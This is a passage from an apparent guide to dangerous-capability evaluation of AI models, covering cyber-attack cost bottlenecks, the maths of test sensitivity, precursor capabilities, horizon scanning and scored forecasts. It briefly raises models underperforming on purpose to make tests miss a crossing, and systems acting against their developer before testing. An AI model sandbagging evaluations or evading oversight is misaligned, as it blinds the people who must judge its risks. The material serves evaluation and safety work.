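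The analysis changes what an evaluator would test. Breaking in was a bottleneck in only four of the 13 attacks and was the model's weakest skill, yet Rodriguez and colleagues found that it gets much of the attention in existing evaluations. Those evaluations often left out evasion, which the model did best.

The costs also show how much a model would have to do. Google's threshold for cyber uplift at the time was a tenfold reduction in the cost of a high-impact attack. If stage $j$ takes a share $w_j$ of the cost and the model saves a fraction $s_j$ of it, the remaining cost is

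$$1 - \sum_j w_j s_j.$$

A model that did all the weaponization for free would reduce the average cost by only 36%. For a tenfold reduction, it would have to make the five most expensive stages free, so success at one bottleneck can't show that a model has crossed this threshold. But failure at one can rule it out, because the total can't fall by more than a factor of ten if the model doesn't help at all with a stage that takes at least 10% of the cost. An evaluator short of time should probably start with the bottleneck where the model looks weakest, since a convincing failure there may make further tests unnecessary.

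The failure does have to be convincing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, that better tools may come out after the test, and that an attacker could use a second model for the step the tested model can't do.

The cost estimates are also rough. Six of the 13 attacks had only one estimator, though a second expert commented on the result. Including a single attack, SolarWinds, raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The figures are for a skilled professional, and a stage that takes an expert two days may be impossible for a beginner. An evaluator worried about beginners should therefore look for the step that stops them, even if it is easy for an expert.

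### How tests miss a crossing

An evaluator that knows which skills to test must still divide its effort between easier and harder tests of them. The theoretical model by Bova and colleagues applies to this choice. In the model, the latest AI system has a true level of danger, $y_t$, which rises over time on a scale from 0 to 10. The evaluator estimates $y_t$ as the highest level that any test detects.

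*Test sensitivity*, written $r(y)$, is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level $y$ in a system that has reached that level. If the rate is 0.5, the tests covering a strip of the scale 0.1 wide have about a 5% chance of detecting something. Tests for levels above $y_t$ detect nothing, because the system can't do those things yet.

For the highest detected level to be no more than $y$, all the tests between $y$ and $y_t$ have to fail. In a strip of width $du$, they fail with probability $1 - r(u)\,du$. Multiplying the probabilities for all the strips, and making the strips ever narrower, gives

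$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If the threshold is at 5, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing so far is $F(5)$. This chance is 1 when the system reaches the threshold, and it falls as the system becomes more dangerous and able to pass more of the tests.

Bova and colleagues compare a stronger testing programme with a weaker one whose detection rate is a quarter as high. They don't state the rates in the text, but rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. In the table, a crossing counts as missed if no test has detected it by the time the system reaches 10.

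| Case | Stronger programme misses | Weaker programme misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady testing over the whole scale, threshold at 5 | $e^{-10}$, or less than 0.01% | $e^{-2.5}$, or 8% |
| Rate drops to 0.1 above 6, threshold at 5 | $e^{-2.4}$, or 9% | $e^{-0.9}$, or 41% |
| Rate drops to 0.1 above 6, threshold at 8 | $e^{-0.2}$, or 82% | $e^{-0.2}$, or 82% |

These match the published figures, although the one for the higher threshold is only "a chance of more than 80%". The position of that threshold is also an inference, but 8 is consistent with those figures.

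When the threshold is 8, the stronger programme has no advantage, because all its extra effort went into tests below 6. A developer can get into this position without noticing, by raising its threshold or by letting models outgrow a good set of tests.

The average delay before detection can be misleading because it includes only the crossings that somebody detected. When testing becomes sparser, late crossings are more likely to go undetected, so the weaker programme's average delay falls, from about 1.5 steps on the scale to 1.27.

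Evaluators can also use the formula to decide where to add tests. Suppose the weaker programme, with its threshold at 5 and few tests above 6, can add 1 to the integral. It could raise the rate from 0.5 to 1.5 between 5 and 6, or from 0.1 to 0.35 between 6 and 10. Either way, the chance of missing the crossing altogether falls from 41% to 15%. But the first option has a 78% chance of detecting the crossing by the time the system reaches 6, compared with 39% for the second. If both cost the same, the new tests should go just above the threshold.

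Tests below the threshold can't detect a crossing, but they show how close it is. Suppose an evaluator reverses the usual pattern and has an average of 0.1 tests per unit of danger below level 6 and 2 per unit above it. When the true danger reaches 5, the highest level detected will average about 1.1, compared with 4.5 at a steady rate of 2. With so few easy tests, the evaluator would think it had years to prepare when the system was already at the threshold.

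Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level and harder ones. They also simulate a developer that invests heavily in tests at first and then cuts back under competitive pressure. Its estimates stay accurate for a while, and during that time the developer would see no sign of a problem. Once the systems outgrow the early tests, the error grows quickly.

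### What the theory leaves out

A single scale assumes that levels of danger come in a fixed order, but test results don't always fit that order. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 of 28 medium hacking challenges and 6 of 12 hard ones, half of each. A single number also can't represent danger that comes from a combination of skills, such as hacking and persuasion.

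The theory also has no false positives, so adding tests can only improve the estimate. In practice, if 50 independent tests each had a 1% chance of a false positive, there would be a 39% chance of at least one. Since the estimate is the highest level detected, one false positive on a very hard test is enough to make it far too high. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved two hard hacking challenges through unintended shortcuts, which could have been false positives. Google counted them only after experts read the transcripts and concluded that the model could probably have solved them as intended.

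Another assumption is that one test missing a crossing doesn't make the next test more likely to miss it. A faulty set-up, or a model that underperforms on purpose, could make every test miss it. If there is a 10% chance of that, even the stronger programme with steady testing would miss at least 10% of crossings, instead of fewer than one in 10,000.

Nobody has measured $r(y)$ for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and found the rates too difficult to infer. But whatever the exact percentages are, effort spent far below a threshold doesn't help to detect a crossing.

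### Do dangerous capabilities give warning?

A precursor capability is a lesser skill that evaluators expect to appear before a dangerous one. For example, an AI system that can break into a whole company network can presumably also find and exploit a single weak machine. The argument is that if models can't yet do the easier task, the harder one is some way off, so developers can keep building until the precursor appears. They then use the time before the dangerous capability arrives to prepare safeguards.

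In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart criticise this argument. The argument assumes that measurable precursors exist and that evaluators will detect them before the dangerous capability emerges. They think both assumptions are poorly supported, and describe two ways the plan could fail.

In one, the tests are too far apart. Suppose a precursor appears six months before the dangerous capability, and a safeguard takes two months to build. The warning is useful only if a test takes place in the first four months. Tests every four months will always manage that, assuming they reliably detect the precursor, but tests every eight months will manage it only half the time. If the gap turns out to be three months instead of six, only the first month is early enough, and even tests every four months have just a 25% chance of giving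 a useful warning. In general, with a gap $g$, a preparation time $w$ and an interval $T$ between tests, the chance is

$$\frac{g-w}{T},$$

up to a maximum of 1. If the safeguard takes longer to build than the gap lasts, no testing schedule is frequent enough, and the developer has to start on the safeguard before it sees any precursor.

In the other failure, the dangerous capability appears at the same time as the precursor, perhaps because a single advance produced both, or it appears without the expected precursor. More frequent testing doesn't help in either case.

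Test results can jump suddenly even when the model stays the same. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software vulnerabilities of one common type. After researchers gave it better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts. An evaluator that tested only when a new model came out would have missed this. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time, which would at least prompt evaluators to test again.

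A dangerous capability that appears without a precursor is less of a problem for misuse than for systems acting on their own. If a model is unexpectedly good at helping hackers, the developer can still discover this by testing the finished model and delay its release, as long as nobody has stolen it. A system that would act against its developer might do so during training or internal use, before those tests. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can't reliably forecast capabilities with current methods. They seem right that evaluations can't rule out a surprise, but improvement in a precursor can still be a good reason to test more.

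### How an early sign changed Google's schedule

In 2025, Google was using alert thresholds set well below the capability levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the alert threshold, no model should reach the dangerous level before the next regular round of tests. This rule applies the timing argument about precursors, and it depends on progress being roughly continuous.

Most of Google's hacking tests had stopped being useful by the time it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the older sets, the model solved 74 of 76 easy challenges and 11 of 13 medium ones, but only one of 13 hard ones. Earlier models had scored about the same, because the challenges were either too easy or too hard to show a change.

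On a newer benchmark, based on the bottleneck analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more than earlier models did, including six of the 12 hard challenges, which Google rates at the level of an experienced professional. Some of the improvement may have come from extra attempts. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each, while the earlier models had 10 to 30. A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt has a 46% chance of solving a challenge in 20 attempts and a 70% chance in 40.

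The result crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the dangerous level. *Gemini 2.5* describes the response as testing cyber capabilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards, because a model might reach the dangerous level in the next few months.

By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the same 12 hard challenges, so the benchmark was almost useless for measuring further progress. Google had expected this and had already worked with an outside company on 13 harder challenges that required complete, multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them. Google also dropped the older tests because they added little. In terms of the theory, it had moved its effort up the difficulty scale before its existing tests stopped being informative.

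The case is decent evidence that an early sign can be useful, though Google might have built the harder tests anyway. The sign would have been much harder to spot with only the older tests, which is a good reason to have some tests of intermediate difficulty.

The later results are less clear evidence about the danger, because Google changed its definition of the dangerous level between the two reports, from a tenfold cost reduction to enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. So Gemini 3 Pro stayed below a different level from the one Gemini 2.5 Pro had approached. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro also didn't reach the alert for CBRN weapons, though an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the previous version of that alert.

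Google says the new definitions are closer to real-world harm, which is a reasonable goal. Google can now also respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. It can test more often or adjust the threshold when progress is too fast for its safety margin. Some adjustment is sensible because an alert that goes off too early wastes effort, but a developer under pressure to release a model could also change the threshold to get rid of an inconvenient warning. Applying both the old and new versions to at least one model would show whether the model or the threshold had changed.

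## Horizon scanning for threats not yet on the list

Google could respond to an early sign of hacking capability because hacking was already on its list. An evaluator gets no such sign for a threat nobody has thought to test for. Horizon scanning is a way to look for these threats. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a systematic search for potentially significant medium- to long-term threats and opportunities that a field doesn't yet recognise well.

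Horizon scanning looks for threats that nobody has listed yet, whereas forecasting puts a probability on a stated event and monitoring follows a known indicator. For example, police worried about burglars using chatbots could forecast the chance that chatbot users will commit a tenth of next year's burglaries, and monitor how many locks are picked each month. To scan, they would ask what else burglars might do with AI. Someone might suggest that burglars could clone a homeowner's voice and use it to ask a neighbour for the spare key, and the police could then forecast and monitor that threat too.

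*Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, says that a survey of people's main concerns isn't a scan either, because it catalogues ideas already in circulation. The MIT survey was of this kind, since its experts rated 24 risks that researchers had already listed.

### How a scan works

Two bioengineering scans run from Cambridge illustrate the usual procedure. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) describe the first in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, and Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) describe the second in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*.

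| Stage | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 27, from the UK and US | 38, from six continents |
| Candidate issues, after merging duplicates | 70 | 83 |
| Issues on the shortlist for discussion | 34 | 41 |
| Issues published | 20 | 20 |

Participants first collect signals, such as an odd result in a new paper or a remark by a colleague, and each submits two to five short candidate issues. The organisers ask for issues that are neither too broad nor too narrow. "Regulation of bioengineering" would be too broad, because it is already well known and too general to act on, while a single symposium would be too narrow. For AI, "crime" would be too broad, and cloned voices that defeat a bank's telephone checks would be about right.

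Everyone then scores every issue in private, from about 1 to 1,000, for a combination of plausibility, novelty and impact. They also say whether they had heard of it before. Some people give high scores to everything, so the organisers convert each score $x$ to

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of that person's own scores. The issues with the highest average $z$ go on the shortlist.

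Before the workshop, each participant researches a few issues, usually ones outside their expertise. In the 2020 scan, every issue had at least two of these researchers, called "cynics", and the person who proposed it couldn't speak until three others had. The group discussed each issue for about ten minutes, then scored it again in private. The 20 highest-scoring issues were published in no particular order because their scores were so close.

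Kemp and colleagues also appointed secret devil's advocates and assigned two of them to propose more speculative issues. Four of their nine proposals reached the final list, compared with about a quarter of all proposals. That is encouraging, but a result at least this good would happen by luck about 15% of the time.

The discussion takes up most of the group's time together. At ten minutes each, 25 people spent about 170 person-hours discussing 41 issues, or more than four person-weeks. But an evaluator could hold a scan between model releases, when the scan wouldn't use up a short access window.

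### Would another panel choose the same issues?

The participants in the 2017 scan didn't agree much. The typical correlation between two people's rankings was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Wintle and colleagues call the overall agreement substantial, which seems overstated, although the agreement was far too strong to be due to chance.

Averaging makes the result more stable. If two panels of $m$ similar people scored the same issues independently, and any two people's scores had a correlation of $r$, the correlation between the panels' averages would be about

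$$\frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.11$ and the 21 people whose scores Wintle and colleagues seem to have compared, this is 0.72. With six people it is only 0.43, so the six-person evaluator from earlier could collect ideas by itself but should ask outsiders to help score them.

The second round of scoring is harder to interpret. Eleven of the final 20 issues in 2020 had been outside the top 20 before the workshop, and Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. But about ten would have come from outside the top 20 even if the second ranking had been unrelated to the first. Only 25 of the 38 participants attended, so the voters had changed too. The discussion may have supplied information that the first scores lacked, or the scores may have been mostly noise. Having two separate groups discuss the same shortlist would help show which explanation is right.

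### How accurate are scans?

The best evidence comes from conservation. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 issues from their first global scan, conducted in 2009. They examined how each issue had developed in the scientific literature and the news, and whether 12 conservation organisations were aware of it or working on it.

Five of the 15 issues had grown greatly in importance, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect, and three hadn't emerged. The share of organisations working on an issue had risen for nine and fallen for six.

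A third of the issues became important, or nearly three-quarters if moderate growth counts. With only 15 issues, the long-run rate of major successes could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The scan's own team also did the review, and could have been generous in rating growth as "moderate". Kemp and colleagues cite another encouraging review, which found a long-running health-sector exercise accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

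Later conservation scans show how much a scan's apparent success depends on how it is judged. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues look back at issues that their 2015 scan "correctly identified", which naturally produces a list of successes. They write that electric cars far exceeded the projection that 2% of passenger cars might be electric by 2020, because electric cars made up about 5% of sales that year. But the International Energy Agency put the electric share of cars on the road at about 1% at the end of 2020, half the projected figure.

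The 2016 scan even included artificial superintelligence. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues report in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* that this issue has developed rapidly. But their examples are mostly ordinary uses of AI, such as identifying species in photographs, and an issue defined that broadly is almost bound to appear to have developed.

A successful scan can also look like a failed one, because the threats it identifies may be prevented. The 2016 list included unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, but an international agreement that took effect in 2021 banned it for at least 16 years, and the threat didn't materialise. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether listing an issue changes what happens to it.

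The hit rate also leaves out the issues the panel missed. A list with 11 of the little-known issues that became important to conservation in the decade after 2009 caught 92% of them if there were 12, but only 11% if there were 100. The 2014 scan's organisers suggested measuring the share of emerging issues that scanners fail to identify, but that would require a complete list of what emerged.

A simpler check would be to follow the rejected issues too. Kemp and colleagues published their score sheets, so in 2030 somebody could compare the 20 issues they chose with the 60 or so they rejected. If the rejected issues had turned out to matter as much as the chosen ones, the scoring would not have improved the selection.

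A low hit rate may be acceptable to an evaluator. If a quick question set for each new entry takes half a person-week and only one entry in 15 turns out to be a real threat, each discovery takes 7.5 person-weeks. That could be worthwhile for finding a serious threat a year early.

### Two early lists of AI threats

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, and described possible attacks on digital, physical and political security without ranking them. Their list was broader than a standard horizon scan's because it could include well-known threats.

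Their digital scenarios have proved largely accurate. They expected AI to automate personalised phishing and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and both have happened, though language models didn't make them easy until about the end of the five years. They also expected realistic fake video and automated disinformation. Their physical scenarios concentrated on drones and other robots. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, but many of them still have human pilots. The 2026 conservation scan mentions hundreds of thousands of drones produced each year that trail a fibre-optic cable to prevent jamming.

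The report's biggest omission was biology. None of its listed scenarios involved an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, but by 2023 Shevlane and colleagues had included weapons acquisition in their list, and nearly all evaluators now test for it. The report covered only deliberate misuse by people, so models that misbehave on their own were outside its scope.

In *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London ranked 20 possible crimes drawn from research, news and fiction. At a two-day workshop, 31 people from universities, companies and government sorted the crimes by harm, criminal profit, how achievable they were, and how hard they would be to stop. They were looking about 15 years ahead, so some of the crimes may still become common. The table lists all six crimes of high concern and two of the others, with a rough judgement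 of where each stands today.

| Crime | Concern in 2020 | Situation in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating a person in audio or video | High | Common |
| Using driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Rare, if it happens at all |
| Tailored phishing | High | Common |
| Disrupting systems that AI controls | High | No well-known large-scale case |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | Some serious cases |
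| AI-written fake news | High | Common, but its effects are disputed |
| Cyberattacks that use machine learning | Medium | Serious and growing quickly |
| Small robots that enter houses to help burglars | Low | No sign of a trend |

The participants were right about impersonation, their greatest concern. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. The participants were also right to worry little about the burglar robots, which a cage behind the letterbox would stop.

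For an evaluator, the most important error in the 2020 ranking was placing cyberattacks below weaponised cars. An evaluator who followed it would have tested for help with weaponised cars first. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The 2020 list also had no separate entry for AI-generated sexual images of children, which have since become a serious problem for the police.

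Three of the six top crimes are now common, which is a decent result. But both groups were better at naming threats than at predicting which would matter most, and both left out something important.

Asking people in a neighbouring field can fill such gaps. A Swiss government laboratory holds a regular conference on developments that might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and it invited a small drug-discovery company to discuss how someone might misuse its AI. The company had never considered the question. Its scientists took a model that normally avoided toxic molecules and made it seek them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, as Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Designing a molecule is much easier than making it, but the invitation still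 led the company to identify a new threat.

### Keeping a slot for the unknown

In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases, alongside named ones such as Ebola and Lassa fever. The name stood for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. Scientists can't develop a vaccine for an unknown virus, but they can work on methods that adapt quickly to a new one.

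Covid-19 arrived two years later. Kemp and colleagues note that many early vaccine candidates came from platforms that scientists had developed for other diseases. The panel had listed such platforms in the 2017 scan but badly misjudged the timing, placing them among the issues that would be most relevant in more than ten years.

It's hard to say how much credit the open slot on WHO's list deserves, because work on vaccine platforms had begun before 2018 and the list already included two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. But the idea seems sound, and in 2024 WHO's advisers extended it by recommending research on whole families of viruses, so that what researchers learn about one virus would help with an unknown virus in the same family.

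An evaluator could keep a similar slot for general preparation and open-ended testing. The preparation would help with almost any threat, and could include a secure test environment, tools for running agents, and agreements with specialists who can start at short notice. In open-ended testing, skilled people explore a model without a list and look for surprises in the records of other tests. With one week of access, the six-person team had half a person-week left after its question sets and agent tasks, which it could reasonably use for two or three days of exploration.

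The slot needs rules, because a category called "unknown" can easily stay empty or be used for somebody's favourite project. One person should be responsible for it and write down what they tried. The team should also agree in advance on what would justify a proper test, such as a plausible threat model plus one worrying result.

Developers have made some commitments to look for new threats. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". The EU code of practice requires its signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, and to include open-ended testing in their evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on misuse they have detected. These reports are a good source of signals for a scan, but they leave out any misuse the companies missed.

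No AI institute or major developer appears to have published a full horizon scan, with private scoring, discussion and a shortlist, in 2025 or 2026, though some may run them internally. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. The lack of published scans seems like an oversight, since the workshop for one takes only a few person-weeks.

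### What to do with the shortlist

The main objection to scanning is that long lists take up attention. An annual scan with 15 new issues would add 7.5 person-weeks of work on question sets for every model, more than the six-person team has in a one-week window. Most new issues should therefore get an hour or two of thought rather than a test. Someone should try to write a threat model for each, and drop the issue if they can't describe a credible path to severe harm.

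Vivid ideas may also score too well. Weaponised driverless cars are easy to picture, which may be why they came near the top of the 2020 crime ranking. Using a single score for plausibility, novelty and impact makes this worse, because a dramatic impact can hide a weak case for plausibility. Kemp and colleagues considered separate scores but decided this would burden participants for little benefit. Separate scores would be worth the effort for an evaluator, which needs both probability and severity to estimate expected harm.

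Even a perfect shortlist wouldn't tell an evaluator what to test first, because scanners deliberately remove well-known issues. Wintle and colleagues stress that their 20 issues aren't necessarily the most important. They dropped some subjects as too familiar, including the extreme risk from malicious small groups with growing access to resources, which is close to the threat that biological evaluations now concentrate on. The organisers of the 2026 conservation scan normally treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of participants had heard of it. Six submissions about funding cuts never reached scoring because the cuts were already happening.

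Horizon scanning can also be too slow for AI. Wintle and colleagues held their workshop in November 2016 and published the results a year later. An equivalent list of AI threats could be out of date by then. An evaluator should use its shortlist as soon as the workshop ends and repeat a smaller scan every few months.

One entry from the 2026 conservation scan shows how this could work. Biologists have made mirror-image versions of some of the molecules of life, and a complete mirror-image cell might evade immune systems and existing drugs. That threat would be severe enough for any evaluator's list. But nobody has yet built the mirror-image machinery a cell needs to make proteins or copy itself, so a model probably couldn't help anyone build a working cell today. The evaluator could leave the threat untested for now, add a few questions to its next biology set, and reconsider when a laboratory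 reports building one of the missing parts.

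## Forecasts of AI capabilities and how they scored

An evaluator that doesn't test whether models can help someone build mirror-image cells is assuming that they won't be able to soon. A forecast attaches a number and a date to such an assumption, so that people can check it later. If forecasts of AI capabilities were reliable, an evaluator could build each test shortly before needing it. Four exercises since 2022 have produced forecasts that people later compared with what happened.

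### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. They answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate, and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and FRI reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

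Four of those questions were about AI benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages. The other question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

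| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Any one of these results could be bad luck for the superforecasters, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but luck is a less likely explanation for all four. The experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were unrelated, multiplying the four ratios would make the results about 65 times more probable on the experts' forecasts. But the same general improvement in language models led to all four, so it is safer to treat them as roughly one piece of evidence, which favours the experts by about three to one.

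The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the trend. This finding covers all 38 questions, and FRI explains it partly by how many of them involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the AI scores. Still, it gives evaluators a good reason to extend the trend before paying anyone for a forecast.

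People's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about long-term risks, so an evaluator can't use the scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict what would happen in AI in 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through X and the site's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, most were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This group should have been less likely than most to underestimate AI.

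| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
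| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are good on the whole, and two are almost exact, though the accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had a reported score of 24% on that benchmark. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and later ones were about 10 points too high.

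The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, which matters most to an evaluator because it is the only one of the five benchmarks that tests a dangerous capability directly. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents left and suggests two causes. Some people didn't extend the existing trend, and many thought developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny.

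An outdated number in the survey materials may also explain half of the error. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the materials gave the best existing score as 35%, when the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given a forecast of 72% from the correct starting point.

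Some forecasters did anticipate the progress on Cybench. Staff of the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very rapid progress, did particularly well on it, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But they did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than there was. Their accuracy on Cybench may reflect some knowledge of hacking or just general optimism about AI progress.

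### Forecasting a company's own risk ratings

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' danger ratings during 2025. At the time, OpenAI rated the danger in each of four areas as low, medium, high or critical.

Published accounts differ on the starting ratings. AI Digest's interim report lists CBRN as low and cybersecurity as medium, while Epoch AI reverses the two. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which came out in the survey's first week, matches Epoch AI's account. It rates CBRN and persuasion medium and cybersecurity and autonomy low, the same ratings as for the earlier o1-preview.

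| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI stopped tracking it |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes, according to Epoch AI |

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* raised the rating for autonomy to medium but left cybersecurity at low. OpenAI later raised cybersecurity to medium for deep research, a tool that carries out long investigations on the web.

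The CBRN outcome is debatable. When OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, AI Digest expected to leave the question unanswered because the new version tracks biology and chemistry differently. Epoch AI later counted the outcome as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original definition of "high", which includes meaningfully helping someone with basic training to create a threat.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

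$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts score 0.14 on autonomy and cybersecurity alone. Including CBRN as a yes, which is a disputed ruling, raises their score to 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

The 30% forecast for CBRN also went out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, five weeks after the survey closed. In a passage that AI Digest quotes, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon. Anyone who read that and forecast again would presumably have given a probability well above 30%.

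### When AI would match a team of virologists

The third exercise produced the largest error in timing. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about 13 possible AI capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent didn't expect this until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. FRI and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025.

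The same study was the source of the 0.3% and 1.5% used earlier for threat A, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. These are the median experts' answers under a wider set of assumptions, from FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025):

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
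| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these numbers, AI adds 0.95 percentage points and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or nearly 90% of the increase. That is encouraging if it's right, but nobody can check it the way they can check a benchmark forecast.

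There is some reason to doubt these estimates. The experts gave a slightly lower risk to a world where half of non-experts can make influenza than to one where a model does well on a written test, although the first sounds far more dangerous. The difference is small for a group of 46, so it may be noise. Even so, the experts don't seem to have distinguished much between a test score and the ability it is supposed to indicate.

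### Novices in a laboratory

Only the fourth exercise includes a direct measurement of what people can do with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

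The main question was how many participants would complete three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, made before the forecasters knew the results, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The trial's planners had made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

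| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual result, even though they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant.

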